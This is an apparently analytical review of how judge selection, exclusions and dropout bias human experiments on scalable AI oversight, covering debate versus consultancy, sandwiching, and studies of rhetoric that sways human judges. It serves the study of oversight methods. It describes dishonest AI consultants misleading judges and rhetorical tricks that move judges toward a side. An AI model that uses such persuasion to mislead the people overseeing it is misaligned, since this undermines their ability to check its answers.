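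*HelpCoach* (2026) recruited 56 students to learn a web-programming tool with a chatbot and randomly assigned them to an ordinary version or one that coached them in asking for help. It excluded anyone who had a perfect score on a separate prior-knowledge test, had taken part in an earlier study or had sent the chatbot fewer than three messages during the study, which left 40 students. The knowledge test is a sound way to remove people with little left to learn.

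The minimum-message rule is riskier because it excludes students after assignment, and coaching may change how many messages they send. In the MMLU transcripts, participants were most accurate on the questions where they sent no messages, so the rule could remove some of the people who needed the least help.

### Later sandwiching experiments

Some researchers have avoided the problem of strong participants by replacing people with language models. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a method that breaks website planning into many small multiple-choice decisions, so that a non-expert can guide the model that writes the detailed requirements. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the document, it included 55% of the intended requirements with their method, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation.

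Another language model simulated the users in this test, which covered 37 websites. It received the intended requirements and instructions to behave like a non-expert. A simulated user never quits or turns out to be skilled at web development, but it may not behave like a real non-expert. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulation against some real interactions and also hired one non-expert, who worked through 10 cases. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but a single participant cannot show how much the benefit varies between people.

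In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied real beginners, though to measure the risk of misuse rather than to test oversight. They classified their 57 participants as biology novices by self-reported background, not by their scores on the tasks. Participants with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models alone often did better. This fits the prediction that people with little knowledge add little to a strong model. However, some participants had experience evaluating or prompting models, so they were not necessarily beginners at using them.

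*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used weaker language models as judges of stronger ones and reported how accurate each model was alone, so readers can confirm that every judge knew less than the models advising it. The paper also tested a more capable judge to see whether the protocols worked differently for it, and reported those results in a separate analysis. Experimenters who work with people could likewise analyze their strongest participants separately.

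## Training and filtering the judges in debate experiments

Early experiments on whether debate helps human judges had conflicting results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gave judges arguments and counter-arguments about two possible answers and found no improvement. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. All three teams used questions from QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching experiment, but chose their judges very differently. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) later found a similar advantage for debate when people judged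 claims about COVID-19.

| Experiment | Candidates | Judges used | Judgments per judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 144 applicants | 16 | Not reported | 78% with arguments, 81% without |
| Michael and colleagues | Not reported | 19 | About 22 | 84% debate, 74% consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | 30 workers | 21 | About 45 | 88% debate, 78% consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | 650 survey respondents | 68 for consultancy, 51 for debate | 6.6 consultancies, 8.8 debates | 70% debate, 60% consultancy |

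The accuracies in the top row leave out questions on which judges abstained. Those in the second row are for human debaters and consultants.

### Hiring for a particular skill

Parrish and colleagues advertised on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and asked applicants for two short pieces of writing, one of them a persuasive story about their favorite fruit. They rated 56 of the 144 applicants as "strong hires" and hired 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. In a pilot, these 32 answered each question from quotations, with or without arguments, then answered again after up to five minutes with the full text. The researchers kept the 16 who did best on the second round of answers.

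In the main experiment, judges had the text and five minutes for each judgment, as in the pilot. The pilot had therefore selected people who can find an answer in a text quickly, and such people need arguments less. Without arguments, 81% of the answers they gave were right, so arguments could have corrected at most about one answer in five.

This is unlikely to fully explain the null result. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had already found no benefit from a single round of arguments in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, which used crowd workers from Mechanical Turk as judges.

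Judges in the two-turn experiment could also abstain, and the main significance test excluded abstentions. Judges abstained on 7% to 8% of questions at first, and on 20% to 26% after the researchers raised the reward for abstaining. Arguments changed these rates by at most about 3 percentage points, so excluding abstentions probably biased the test little. The test may also be missing some judges, because one reported test statistic has 12 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to 13 people if every judge worked under every condition. In that case, three of the 16 judges either left or had incomplete data.

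Michael and colleagues used no qualification test but recruited people with relevant experience. Twelve of their 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of experience in Jewish legal argument. All took turns as debaters and judges. Competitive debaters have a lot of practice at weighing two opposing speeches, but probably less at getting the truth out of a single dishonest adviser.

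They also had more practice with debate during the study. Debates began in February 2023, but consultancies only in June. Judges saw the correct answer after every session, so some of them had been learning to judge debates for four months before they saw a consultancy. The researchers held feedback sessions to help people catch up, and spent most of that time on consultancy and on judging AI debaters.

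### Tests that favor one protocol

Suppose that half of the candidate judges follow arguments well, and are right 90% of the time in debates and 70% in consultancies. The other half are good at questioning people, and are right 70% of the time in debates and 90% in consultancies. Across all candidates, average accuracy is 80% with either protocol. If researchers test the candidates on debates and keep the better half, the judges they keep will average 90% with debate and 70% with consultancy.

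Random assignment after the test does not remove this 20-point difference, which is real among the people who passed but would be zero across all candidates. A test with equal numbers of debates and consultancies would not produce the difference, because every candidate would average 80%.

Khan and colleagues used a balanced test of this kind. They hired 30 fluent English speakers with strong reasoning skills through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, each worker answered 24 fairly easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. Six questions came with a finished debate to read and six with a finished consultancy. The other twelve used interactive versions of the two protocols, in which the worker could question the AI models.

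In the second week, the workers answered 24 hard questions about science fiction stories, again six of each type, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other workers, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality, which left 21 of the 30 people. The agreement rule would have removed seven or eight people, so the explanation rule can have removed only one or two more.

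The researchers filtered workers by agreement and ignored accuracy because they wanted a method that works without an answer key. When they checked afterwards, accuracy ranked the workers in much the same order as agreement did. The filter was therefore close to an accuracy filter, and it used performance under the protocols that the experiment later compared.

The filter may have helped consultancy more than debate. In the main experiment, judges' performance varied more in consultancies than in debates, mostly because some judges were much better than others at resisting a dishonest consultant. If the same was true in the second week, a worker's rank depended mainly on the consultancies, and the filter removed people whom a single consultant easily misled. In that case, debate's lead would have been larger among all 30 workers than among the 21 who stayed. The nine who left made 216 judgments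 that week, which is enough to check this roughly.

The 21 judges next spent an hour or two on a calibration game and took part in seven smaller experiments, in which each made about 112 more judgments. One of the seven contained only debates, so judges had somewhat more practice with debate, but they got no feedback and so had little to learn from.

The main experiment assigned 47 questions to each judge and produced 953 judgments, 34 fewer than 21 judges would have made if they had all finished. The missing judgments cannot explain why judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Even if all 34 had been in debates and all had been wrong, accuracy would be about 82% with debate, compared with 78% with consultancy.

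### Choosing different judges for each protocol

Rahman and colleagues wanted equal numbers of judges with mainstream and skeptical views about COVID-19, so they surveyed 650 people on Prolific. They shortlisted 158 for clear, consistent answers and demographic balance, then cut these to 68 after looking at how long people took and how thorough they were. All 68 judged consultancies. The researchers then picked 51 of them to judge debates, using "performance metrics prioritizing thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning".

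The consultancy average includes 17 people whom the researchers did not pick for debate, so the two protocols no longer have the same judges.

Based on the published counts, selection could plausibly account for a third of debate's 10.1-point advantage, but hardly for all of it. Suppose the 17 people completed a quarter of the consultancies, in line with their share of the judges. If they were right half the time, the other 51 scored 63.3% with consultancy, and the advantage of debate falls to 6.8 points. For selection to explain the whole advantage, the other 51 would have to have been as accurate with consultancy as they later were with debate (70.1%), and the 17 would have to have been right only 30% of the time, far below chance.

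Judges' accuracy before they received any help supports the same conclusion. It was 63.2% in the debate sessions and 61.4% in the consultancy sessions, so the people chosen for debate started less than 2 percentage points ahead. But this comparison doesn't measure how well judges handle arguments, which is closer to what the researchers selected for.

Practice is a separate problem, since everyone judged consultancies before debates. Reporting the consultancy results of the 51 judges alone would remove the effect of selection, but removing the effect of practice would require half of the judges to start with debates.

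The researchers also discarded incomplete and unusually short sessions, but they do not say how many. Each protocol ended up with exactly 448 sessions. Discarding short sessions could have distorted the result if, for instance, impatient judges had rushed through consultancies when the consultant was obviously wrong. There is little sign of that, because the consultant was right in 218 of the remaining 448 sessions, close to the intended half. Giving honest and dishonest consultancies equal weight would raise accuracy only from 60.0% to 60.7%.

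Debate's overall advantage over consultancy also depends on the mix of judges. Debate beat consultancy by 15 points among judges with mainstream views but by only 5 points among skeptics, which was not statistically significant. The 10-point average applies to a group that the researchers chose to make about half skeptics.

### Judges who do most of the judging

Experiments usually report the share of all judgments that were right, which gives more weight to people who judge more often. Let n be the number of debates a judge completes and a that judge's accuracy. The share of correct judgments is E[na] / E[n], and the definition of covariance turns this into

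E[a] + Cov(n,a) / E[n].

The second term is how much the reported accuracy exceeds the average judge's accuracy. It has the same form as the dropout error, but uses the number of judgments each judge made instead of whether a person stayed.

For example, suppose 18 judges complete 5 debates each and are right 80% of the time, while two enthusiasts complete 30 each and are always right. The average judge is right 82% of the time, but accuracy across all debates is 88%. If every judge completes the same number of consultancies and is equally accurate in both formats, accuracy in consultancy is 82% and debate appears to add 6 percentage points.

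Michael and colleagues reported a somewhat similar pattern. Their two best judges judged 36 of the 154 human debates and were right in all of them. If the debates had been divided equally among the judges, these two would have judged about 16. Without their debates, accuracy falls from 84% to about 79%. The paper does not list their consultancy results separately, so it is unclear how much of debate's 10-point lead over consultancy would remain without them.

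However, removing the two best judges after seeing the results exaggerates their importance. If each of them judged 18 debates, a judge whose true accuracy is 84% would have a 4% chance of a perfect record, so one perfect record among 19 judges would not be surprising.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences in skill between judges. Its coefficients imply that a typical judge is right 86% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy. The difference remained barely significant (p = 0.0487). This is fairly good evidence that unequal contributions did not create the result, but the model does not adjust for the months of extra practice with debate.

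A balanced design keeps individual judges from skewing the comparison between protocols. Khan and colleagues gave each judge about the same number of questions under each protocol, so a very good judge raised the average for every protocol. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each participant judged only one session, so nobody could dominate the results.

### Hard questions and able judges

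Khan and colleagues carefully selected their questions as well as their judges. They used only questions that fewer than half of readers had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the text, but that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. For such questions, a debater can often quote a passage that settles the answer, and a careful judge can recognize it.

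Selecting both hard questions and able judges can increase the measured benefit of debate by more than the two selections would separately. The table shows invented accuracies for judges working alone and then with a debate.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Able judges | 90% to 92% | 60% to 85% |
| Weaker judges | 65% to 80% | 50% to 55% |

Able judges hardly need help with easy questions, and weaker judges cannot follow the arguments about hard ones. With equal numbers in each combination of judge ability and question difficulty, debate adds 11.75 points on average. The average gain rises to 15 points with only hard questions, 13.5 with only able judges, and 25 with both restrictions.

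A question's difficulty also depends on what the judge can see. Parrish and colleagues chose able readers as judges and let them read the text, which puts their experiment near the top left of the table. The judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues saw only the passages that debaters or consultants quoted. Without any text or arguments, Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time, although that figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

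### Whether selection explains the disagreement

Judges' access to the text explains the conflicting results better than strict selection does. Parrish and colleagues kept only 11% of their applicants and still found no benefit from the arguments. They also used a different comparison, testing arguments against reading without arguments, and had no consultancy condition. Debate may help people who cannot read the source but not good readers who have five minutes with it.

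Michael and colleagues suggest the same explanation and two others, that their judges could question the debaters and that they could prolong a debate for as long as they were unsure. Questioning probably matters less, because Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy for debates with and without it.

Experienced judges do not always do better with debate either. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in the 2023 experiment, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. With only 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points in favor of consultancy to 10 points in favor of debate, so it just about includes the advantage that Khan and colleagues found for debate with newer models. GPT-4 was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were still right 87% of the time, which made consultancy look safer than it was with skilled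 human consultants.

### The case for trained judges

A company that relies on people to oversee its AI systems would presumably train them and replace those who do badly, so experiments with trained judges are more relevant to it than experiments with people who have never seen a debate before. Beginners also make mistakes that have little to do with the protocol. In Michael and colleagues' study, even with experienced judges, 38% of the wrong decisions in human debates involved a judge missing a clear argument, and 25% involved a judge stopping after a single round. The paper recommends calibration training and continuous feedback for future judges.

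Khan and colleagues trained judges on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. This also resembles the situation of real supervisors, who could practice on problems with known answers but would have to work on problems whose answers are unknown.

But an experiment with trained judges supports a narrower claim. The 88% accuracy comes from 21 people who were recruited through referrals, passed the filter and had each made about 160 judgments before the main experiment began. If the nine people who failed the filter had judged debates with 70% accuracy, the average for all 30 would have been about 83%. An employer would need to know both figures and the cost of hiring 30 people to get 21 judges.

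Filtering by agreement also counts against the few candidates who see through a false argument that persuades most of the others. This was not a serious problem in the 2024 experiment, where agreement and accuracy ranked candidates similarly. With AI systems that are better at deceiving people, the filter could remove the judges an oversight program most needs.

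## A reading-speed cutoff in a 2026 debate experiment

Researchers sometimes remove judges for how they behaved during the debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks sway human judges. Of the 400 people who finished, they removed 29 for reading too fast. Readers can use the published counts to work out how much this could have changed the result.

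### The experiment

Liu and colleagues had language models write debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one side accuses the real culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Side A always speaks first. Judges read the debate but not the story. Each story has one plain debate as a baseline and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates.

In a manipulated debate, one side uses one of four kinds of rhetoric. It keeps returning to a fact from its opening statement, adds an extra supporting reason, describes ordinary evidence in technical jargon, or relies on a logical fallacy. The other side's text stays the same.

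Each participant judged one debate. When side A used the rhetoric, 66.9% of judges chose side A, compared with 49.7% when side B used it. This difference combines the effect of giving side A the rhetoric with the effect of taking it away from side B, so the researchers halved it to get a shift of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using the rhetoric (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Judges identified the culprit about 51% of the time, close to chance.

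### Who went missing, and when

Prolific recorded 448 submissions. Two timed out, and participants returned 46, meaning they gave up their place in the study. Of the 400 people who finished, the researchers removed 29 for reading at 400 words per minute or faster and 2 for failing a story check, which left 369. The check came after the verdict and asked what had happened in the story. One of the correct answers was "A student went missing."

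Among the 46 returns, only people who quit after reaching their main debate could have made the groups differ, and the paper does not report how many did. Liu and colleagues assigned debates in the order in which people passed a comprehension check on the instructions. Anyone who failed it twice could not continue and received no pay, so many of the 46 may never have been assigned a debate. Everyone who passed then did the same practice debate. People who quit at that point had not yet seen their main debate, so it cannot have caused them to leave.

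The researchers deserve credit for running the comprehension check before assignment, and for publishing a table of exclusions and a list of departures from their preregistered plan.

### A speed limit that depends on the text

The reading-speed cutoff is a post-assignment exclusion, because the researchers measured each judge's speed on the debate they received. Jargon may slow readers down, and predictable arguments may lead them to skim. Adding a supporting reason also makes the text longer.

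A debate's length can affect a judge's measured reading speed even if the judge reads at a constant pace. Suppose a judge reads 450 words per minute and spends two seconds opening and closing each of the six turns. If the measurement includes those seconds, the judge's speed is 392 words per minute on the shortest debate, which has about 610 words, and 406 on the longest, which has about 830. The cutoff would then exclude this judge after the longest debate but not after the shortest.

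The limit was also stricter than the website's own countdown, which assumed a reading speed of 600 words per minute and had to finish before judges could open the next turn. Judges could get through the shortest debate in 61 seconds, but had to spend about 92 seconds on it to remain in the analysis. Liu and colleagues explain that clicking as soon as the countdown ends suggests a judge has not read the turn properly. That is reasonable, but the limit of 400 words per minute is the top of the range they cite as typical for silent reading, so it may also have removed some fast readers.

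The researchers preregistered that they would exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but they did not define either check or mention reading speed. The paper discloses the reading-speed cutoff as a deviation from the preregistration without saying whether the researchers chose it before they saw the results. Nothing suggests that they chose the cutoff to favor a particular result, but fixing it in advance would have ruled this out.

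### Putting the excluded judges back

The paper gives the planned number of judges (20 for each baseline debate and 5 for each manipulated one) and the number in the final analysis, but it does not list exclusions by group.

| Debates | Planned judges | Judges analyzed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 72 | 8 (10.0%) |
| Rhetoric on side A | 160 | 148 | 12 (7.5%) |
| Rhetoric on side B | 160 | 149 | 11 (6.9%) |

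Debates with an added reason lost 8 of 80 judges, compared with 15 of 240 for the other three kinds of rhetoric combined. This fits the concern about length, but the difference could easily be chance, and the baseline debates, which had no added text, also lost 8 of 80.

The 8.6-point shift compares the two manipulated groups, which lost almost the same number of people. To see how much those people could matter, let m be the number of the 23 excluded judges who chose the manipulated side. Among the judges who remained, 99 chose side A when A used the rhetoric and 74 chose it when B did. With all 160 judges back in each group, the shift is

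(14 + m) / 320.

The shift is 4.4 points if none of the 23 chose the manipulated side, 11.6 if all of them did, and about 8 if they guessed at random. The study's regression model would give the same figures, because with equal groups it reduces to this calculation.

The lowest figure is still positive, although its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1 to 10. The shift would remain statistically significant if at least 4 of the 23 chose the manipulated side. If they guessed at random, the chance that fewer than 4 would choose that side is about 1 in 4,000, so the exclusions are very unlikely to have created the effect.

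These figures assume that the 400 people who finished were spread across the debates exactly as planned. No published group size exceeds its planned number, which is consistent with this assumption, but returned submissions could have left some places empty or overfilled others. The excluded judges gave verdicts, and Liu and colleagues say they have released the participants' responses. If those include the excluded judges' verdicts, anyone can calculate a single number to replace the range.

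The 48 people who never finished create more uncertainty. In the worst case, all of them quit during the main debate, about 38 of them while reading a manipulated one, and the shift could be anywhere from −1.4 to 15.6 points. The shift is unlikely to be near either end, but reporting the stage at which each person left would have narrowed the range considerably.

The exclusions matter more for the smaller comparisons. The added reason produced a shift of 11.1 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). If the eight judges excluded from this comparison were included, the shift could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points. At the upper end, it would probably be significant even after correcting for the four kinds of rhetoric tested.

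The baseline is also uncertain. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose side A, compared with 66.9% when A used the rhetoric. If the lost judges are ignored, rhetoric appears to have helped side B by 21 points and hurt side A by 4. But if all eight lost baseline judges had chosen side B, the baseline would fall to 63.8%, and rhetoric would seem to help side A as well. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the rhetoric helps the side that speaks first.

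All eight baseline losses came from two of the four stories. If the losses had fallen on the 80 planned judges at random, the chance of such a split would be about 1 in 190, but the pattern deserves some skepticism because it was noticed only afterwards. The assignment schedule may be the cause. It appears to give the baseline debate to the first four people in each block of twenty, starting with the first story. If so, people who rushed through the instructions would have been more likely to get an early baseline debate each time the researchers opened more places. The two manipulated groups are less exposed to this problem because their places in the schedule alternate.

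### The case against excluding people after assignment

In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) advise researchers not to select participants by anything the treatment could have affected. Of the 75 experimental articles they reviewed from three leading political science journals, 35 had selected participants or adjusted the analysis in this way. About a quarter of the 75 had dropped participants or analyzed only a subset.

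Their main example is a civics class meant to increase voting. Suppose researchers compare only students who have little interest in politics after the class. Those who took it are students whom even a good class could not interest, while the control group includes many whom it would have interested. The control students may therefore vote more often, making a useful class look harmful. A reading-speed cutoff could cause the same problem in a debate experiment, because people who read a tedious text slowly are probably more patient than people who read a lively one slowly.

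In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) demonstrated the problem by repeating a survey experiment about a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons lab. Each participant read that nuclear weapons would be as effective as conventional ones, moderately more effective, or much more effective. The original researchers had dropped everyone who could not correctly say which version they had read, but the replication kept them.

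Groups with similar loss rates can still differ in who was lost. In two of the replication's groups, 6.4% and 7.5% of participants failed the check, close to the losses in the two manipulated groups of the debate study. But women made up 25% of those who failed in one group and 64% in the other.

Dropping people also weakened the original finding. Many of those who failed had read about a moderate difference in effectiveness and taken it for a large one, and this misreading was part of the article's effect on them. A reading-speed cutoff could remove a similar effect. If jargon makes one side sound so authoritative that a judge stops reading carefully, the rhetoric has worked on that judge, but the cutoff excludes them from the results.

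Aronow and colleagues also derived bounds on the effect for people who would pass the check in any group. Their method finds the largest number of retained people who might have failed in another group, then removes that many of the highest or lowest answers. In the debate study, up to 11 of the 148 judges retained in one group and 12 of the 149 in the other might have failed in the opposite group. This bounds the effect at 5.1 to 13.5 points for judges who would have stayed below the speed limit in either group. The bounds in the nuclear weapons study were too wide to show a difference between the groups.

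### Reasons to exclude people anyway

A common defense of exclusions is that people who ignore the material add noise and hide real effects. *To be or not to be in the sample?*, a simulation study of such exclusions in accounting research, notes that some researchers recommend them to increase statistical power, while others warn that they undermine randomization.

The statistical power that an exclusion rule can save depends on how many judges are inattentive. If the 7% of judges who were excluded from the manipulated debates had all guessed at random, keeping them would require about 16% more recruits to detect the effect as reliably as in a group without guessers, while dropping and replacing them would require 8% more. Avoiding the bias is well worth the extra recruits. If 30% of judges guessed, keeping them would roughly double the number of recruits needed, while dropping and replacing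 them would raise it by 43%. Exclusion would then save many more recruits, but it could also introduce much more bias.

Some researchers want to know the effect on attentive people, since a company would not keep a supervisor who skims. To study them, Aronow and colleagues recommend checking attention before the treatment. But an early check could change how people respond to the treatment. Blackwell and colleagues raise this problem for background questions rather than attention checks, and point out that asking the questions afterwards risks the bias that Montgomery and colleagues describe.

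Liu and colleagues could have measured reading speed in the practice debate and excluded fast readers before anyone saw material that differed between groups. But the practice debate is only about 160 words long, so it gives a rough measure of speed, and some people who read it carefully will still skim the longer debate.

### Debates selected for their effect on AI judges

The researchers also selected the debates. Six language models judged each manipulated debate and the matching baseline. A debate passed if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, the researchers generated a new version and tried again.

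Like a qualification test for judges, this selection keeps the comparison between groups fair but changes which effect the experiment estimates. The 8.6 points are the effect of rhetoric that had already moved at least one AI judge, excluding attempts that had no effect on the models or backfired. Untested rhetoric might have a smaller effect on people.

The test was not very demanding, though. In a story about a stolen trophy, five of the six models already sided with the culprit's accuser in the plain debate. All eight debates that added rhetoric to this side passed because the remaining model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its answer. Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. Suppose three models favor each side at first, and each has a 5% chance of switching at random. About one in eight drafts would then pass even if the rhetoric had no effect. The paper's description of the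 test does not include the number of failed drafts.

The shift among the AI judges, measured the same way as for people, was about 25 points. This does not show that models are three times as easy to sway as people, because the researchers used these same answers to choose which debates to keep. A fair comparison would need new answers from models that had no part in the selection.

Selected rhetoric may still be the right thing to study for AI safety. Training a model to win debates would also favor the arguments that work, and developers might well use AI judges in that training. If so, human supervisors would face something closer to selected arguments than to a random sample. But training could select arguments far more strictly than this test did, so the shift in real oversight could be larger than 8.6 points.

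## Keeping people in long fact-checking studies

Checking a claim about surgery or contract law can take much longer than the few minutes needed to judge a debate about a short detective story. The extra time gives participants more chances to quit and more reason to cut corners. Recchia and colleagues ran one experiment that lasted about an hour and another that asked each person for about 16 hours of research. Both used two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Neither of the protocols they tested improved overall accuracy.

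### An hour with a chatbot

The first experiment had 192 participants from Prolific, who earned £18.16 each. They answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, as in a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was significantly below the model's 75%. People who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

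The researchers first tried to recruit only people who had no professional experience in law or medicine, did not know Lojban, and had already taken a test of logical reasoning. They abandoned this after trying it with 20 people because attrition was "extremely high". They then admitted anyone in the UK with a computer and a 97% approval rate, and gave the reasoning tests at the end of the session.

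*Methodological considerations for behavioral studies relying on response time outcomes* reports that attrition in online studies can exceed 75% within a week, with most of the loss between screening and the first session. Putting everything into one sitting avoids that loss, but without earlier screening the participants could include doctors and lawyers. This probably mattered little, because the unaided score of 55% is barely better than guessing. The lack of reasoning scores for people who quit early is a bigger drawback. Participants with better numeracy were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), so if people with weak numeracy quit more often, the reported accuracy is too high.

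### Minimum times and comprehension checks

Recchia and colleagues excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong, and recruited replacements. They preregistered both rules but do not report how many people they removed or from which group.

A minimum average time per question is easy to meet, because someone can pass by spending seven minutes on one question and 20 seconds on each of the other three. The median time was about seven minutes per question, so the rule may have removed few people.

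The people the researchers removed were not necessarily bad judges. A quick participant could ask the model once and accept its answer, which would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the people who stayed. If the researchers removed a tenth of those who finished, and all of them had done this, putting them back would raise accuracy from 71% to 71.4%. Accuracy would instead fall to 68.9% if they had all guessed, or rise to 73.9% if they had answered everything correctly, which is still below the model's 75%. The finding that people did worse than the model therefore holds unless the researchers excluded many more people.

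The comparison between the two groups is more exposed to selection bias, because both rules treated the groups differently. Reading two arguments takes time, so a careless participant in the arguments group could reach the two-minute average more easily. The comprehension rule was stricter for that group, because its members answered a seventh question in addition to the six everyone answered, with the same limit of three mistakes. A careless participant with an even chance of getting each question wrong would fail 34% of the time with six questions and 50% with seven. Counting only the six shared questions would have made the comprehension rule equally strict for both groups.

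Such a difference could affect the experiment's most encouraging result but is unlikely to explain it alone. On questions that the model had got wrong in advance tests, people who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). Careless people probably accept the model's answer, so removing more of them from one group would make that group look better at catching errors. Each participant saw one such question, so each group gave about 96 answers. With that many answers, a p-value that low requires a difference of roughly 23 percentage points. To produce that difference alone, the rules would have had to remove nearly half of the people who started in the arguments group and almost nobody from the other.

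### Sixteen hours of research

For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues sought more committed people and recruited 106 UK freelancers through Upwork. All had completed a small version of the task, and a project manager or the lead researcher had judged them punctual, committed and cooperative. Each then worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, researched it online for about 20 minutes while recording their screen, and gave a final judgment. A random half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

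The researchers planned a first wave of 70 people, and 67 of them finished. Most workers in the crowd fact-checking studies described earlier did not finish, even though their tasks were much shorter.

However, the researchers allowed substitutes, and at least one participant who was counted as finishing had handed the task to someone else. In such cases, the screening results don't apply to the person who made the judgments. A single substitute cannot change the averages much, because in a group of 33, someone who scored 20 points lower than the original participant would reduce the group's accuracy by 0.6 points.

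### Two waves with different rules

The three missing people left 39 places for the second wave instead of the planned 36.

| | With guiding questions | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (67 people) | 72% | 74% | 0.027 |
| Wave 2 (39 people) | 75% | 74% | 0.54 |
| Both waves | 73% | 74% | 0.19 |

The planned analysis combined both waves and found no significant difference. In the first wave alone, people with the guiding questions did worse. The three missing people cannot account for that whole gap. If all three had been in the guided group, they would have needed to answer about 96% of the questions correctly to close it, and all 106 participants scored below 87.5%. The gap's statistical significance is less secure, since three more people with scores of about 77% would probably have pushed the p-value above 0.05.

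Pay was higher in the second wave, but that may not explain the improvement. People in the first wave earned $840, plus $100 if they summarized their reasoning. In the second wave, the summary was compulsory, and people earned $860 plus $15 for each correct answer. This bonus came to around $500 for someone of average accuracy.

But the instructions changed too. In the first wave, people who reached a conclusion early had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes checking claims in the AI's answer, while in the second they could stop. This could matter because participants tended to become more confident in the AI's answer after doing research, even when that answer was wrong, so making them search for longer may just give them more time to find support for a mistake.

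The second wave also consisted of different people. Even if the researchers had assigned people to waves at random, they could not have separated the effects of the bonus and the instructions, because both changed at once. The difference between the waves may also be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the change in the effect of the guiding questions.

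To test the bonus, researchers would have to offer it to a random half of the participants in one wave. Recchia and colleagues did this in the first experiment, where telling half the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

### When it matters little who leaves

Attrition could hardly have biased accuracy in the main experiment, partly because participants tended to side with the AI, which is worrying in itself. Most of them therefore scored close to the AI's 75% accuracy, and the standard deviation within each group was only 4 to 6 points. If 3 out of 70 people drop out and their scores differ from the rest by 6 points, the average changes by about a quarter of a point.

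Scores varied much more among ten additional people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 90%. If the top scorer had quit, the average would have fallen by almost 2 points. When an experiment compares assisted and unaided people, dropout in the unaided group may therefore distort the result more, even if both groups lose the same number of people.

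### Refilling empty places

Replacing people who leave restores the sample size, but the replacements resemble the people who stayed. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 weak judges quit debate and all 100 strong ones stayed. If the researchers keep recruiting until 200 people have finished, they will need 250 starters, of whom 125 strong and 75 weak judges will finish. Debate still shows a false gain of 3.1 points, but both groups now have 200 members, so a reader sees no sign of dropout.

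Recruitment platforms can replace dropouts automatically. In Ritchey and colleagues' experiment on pay and instructions, Prolific offered each vacated place to a new participant. Forty people finished the first part in each of the four groups, but the numbers who started were 64, 58, 51 and 52. Readers know the starting numbers only because the study was about attrition.

Replacing people who leave can also make the groups differ in when their members joined. If each replacement goes into the group that lost someone, the group with more dropout will contain more late recruits, who may be less experienced or less eager. In the freelancer experiment, the replacements for the three missing people also had different pay and instructions.

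Replacing people who drop out is still useful, because a study that ends up too small can detect only large effects. In *How to maximise retention in longitudinal studies*, a guide published by Prolific, Jones (2026) advises researchers to recruit extra people at the start and open more places if too many drop out. This protects statistical power, but judging the bias requires knowing how many people in each group started, left and joined as replacements.

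### Evidence on retention

The best recent evidence suggests that timing matters more than modest pay rises in studies with repeated sessions. *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits* describes an experiment with 1,798 Prolific participants and five sessions. When sessions were a week apart, 80% of people completed all of them, but only 50% did when they were four weeks apart. Paying £9 an hour instead of £6, with or without a completion bonus, had no significant effect. Jones, apparently describing the same experiment, reports that an 80% increase in effective hourly pay changed retention by less than 3 percentage points. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has an interest in the subject, but it has no obvious reason to play down the value of pay.

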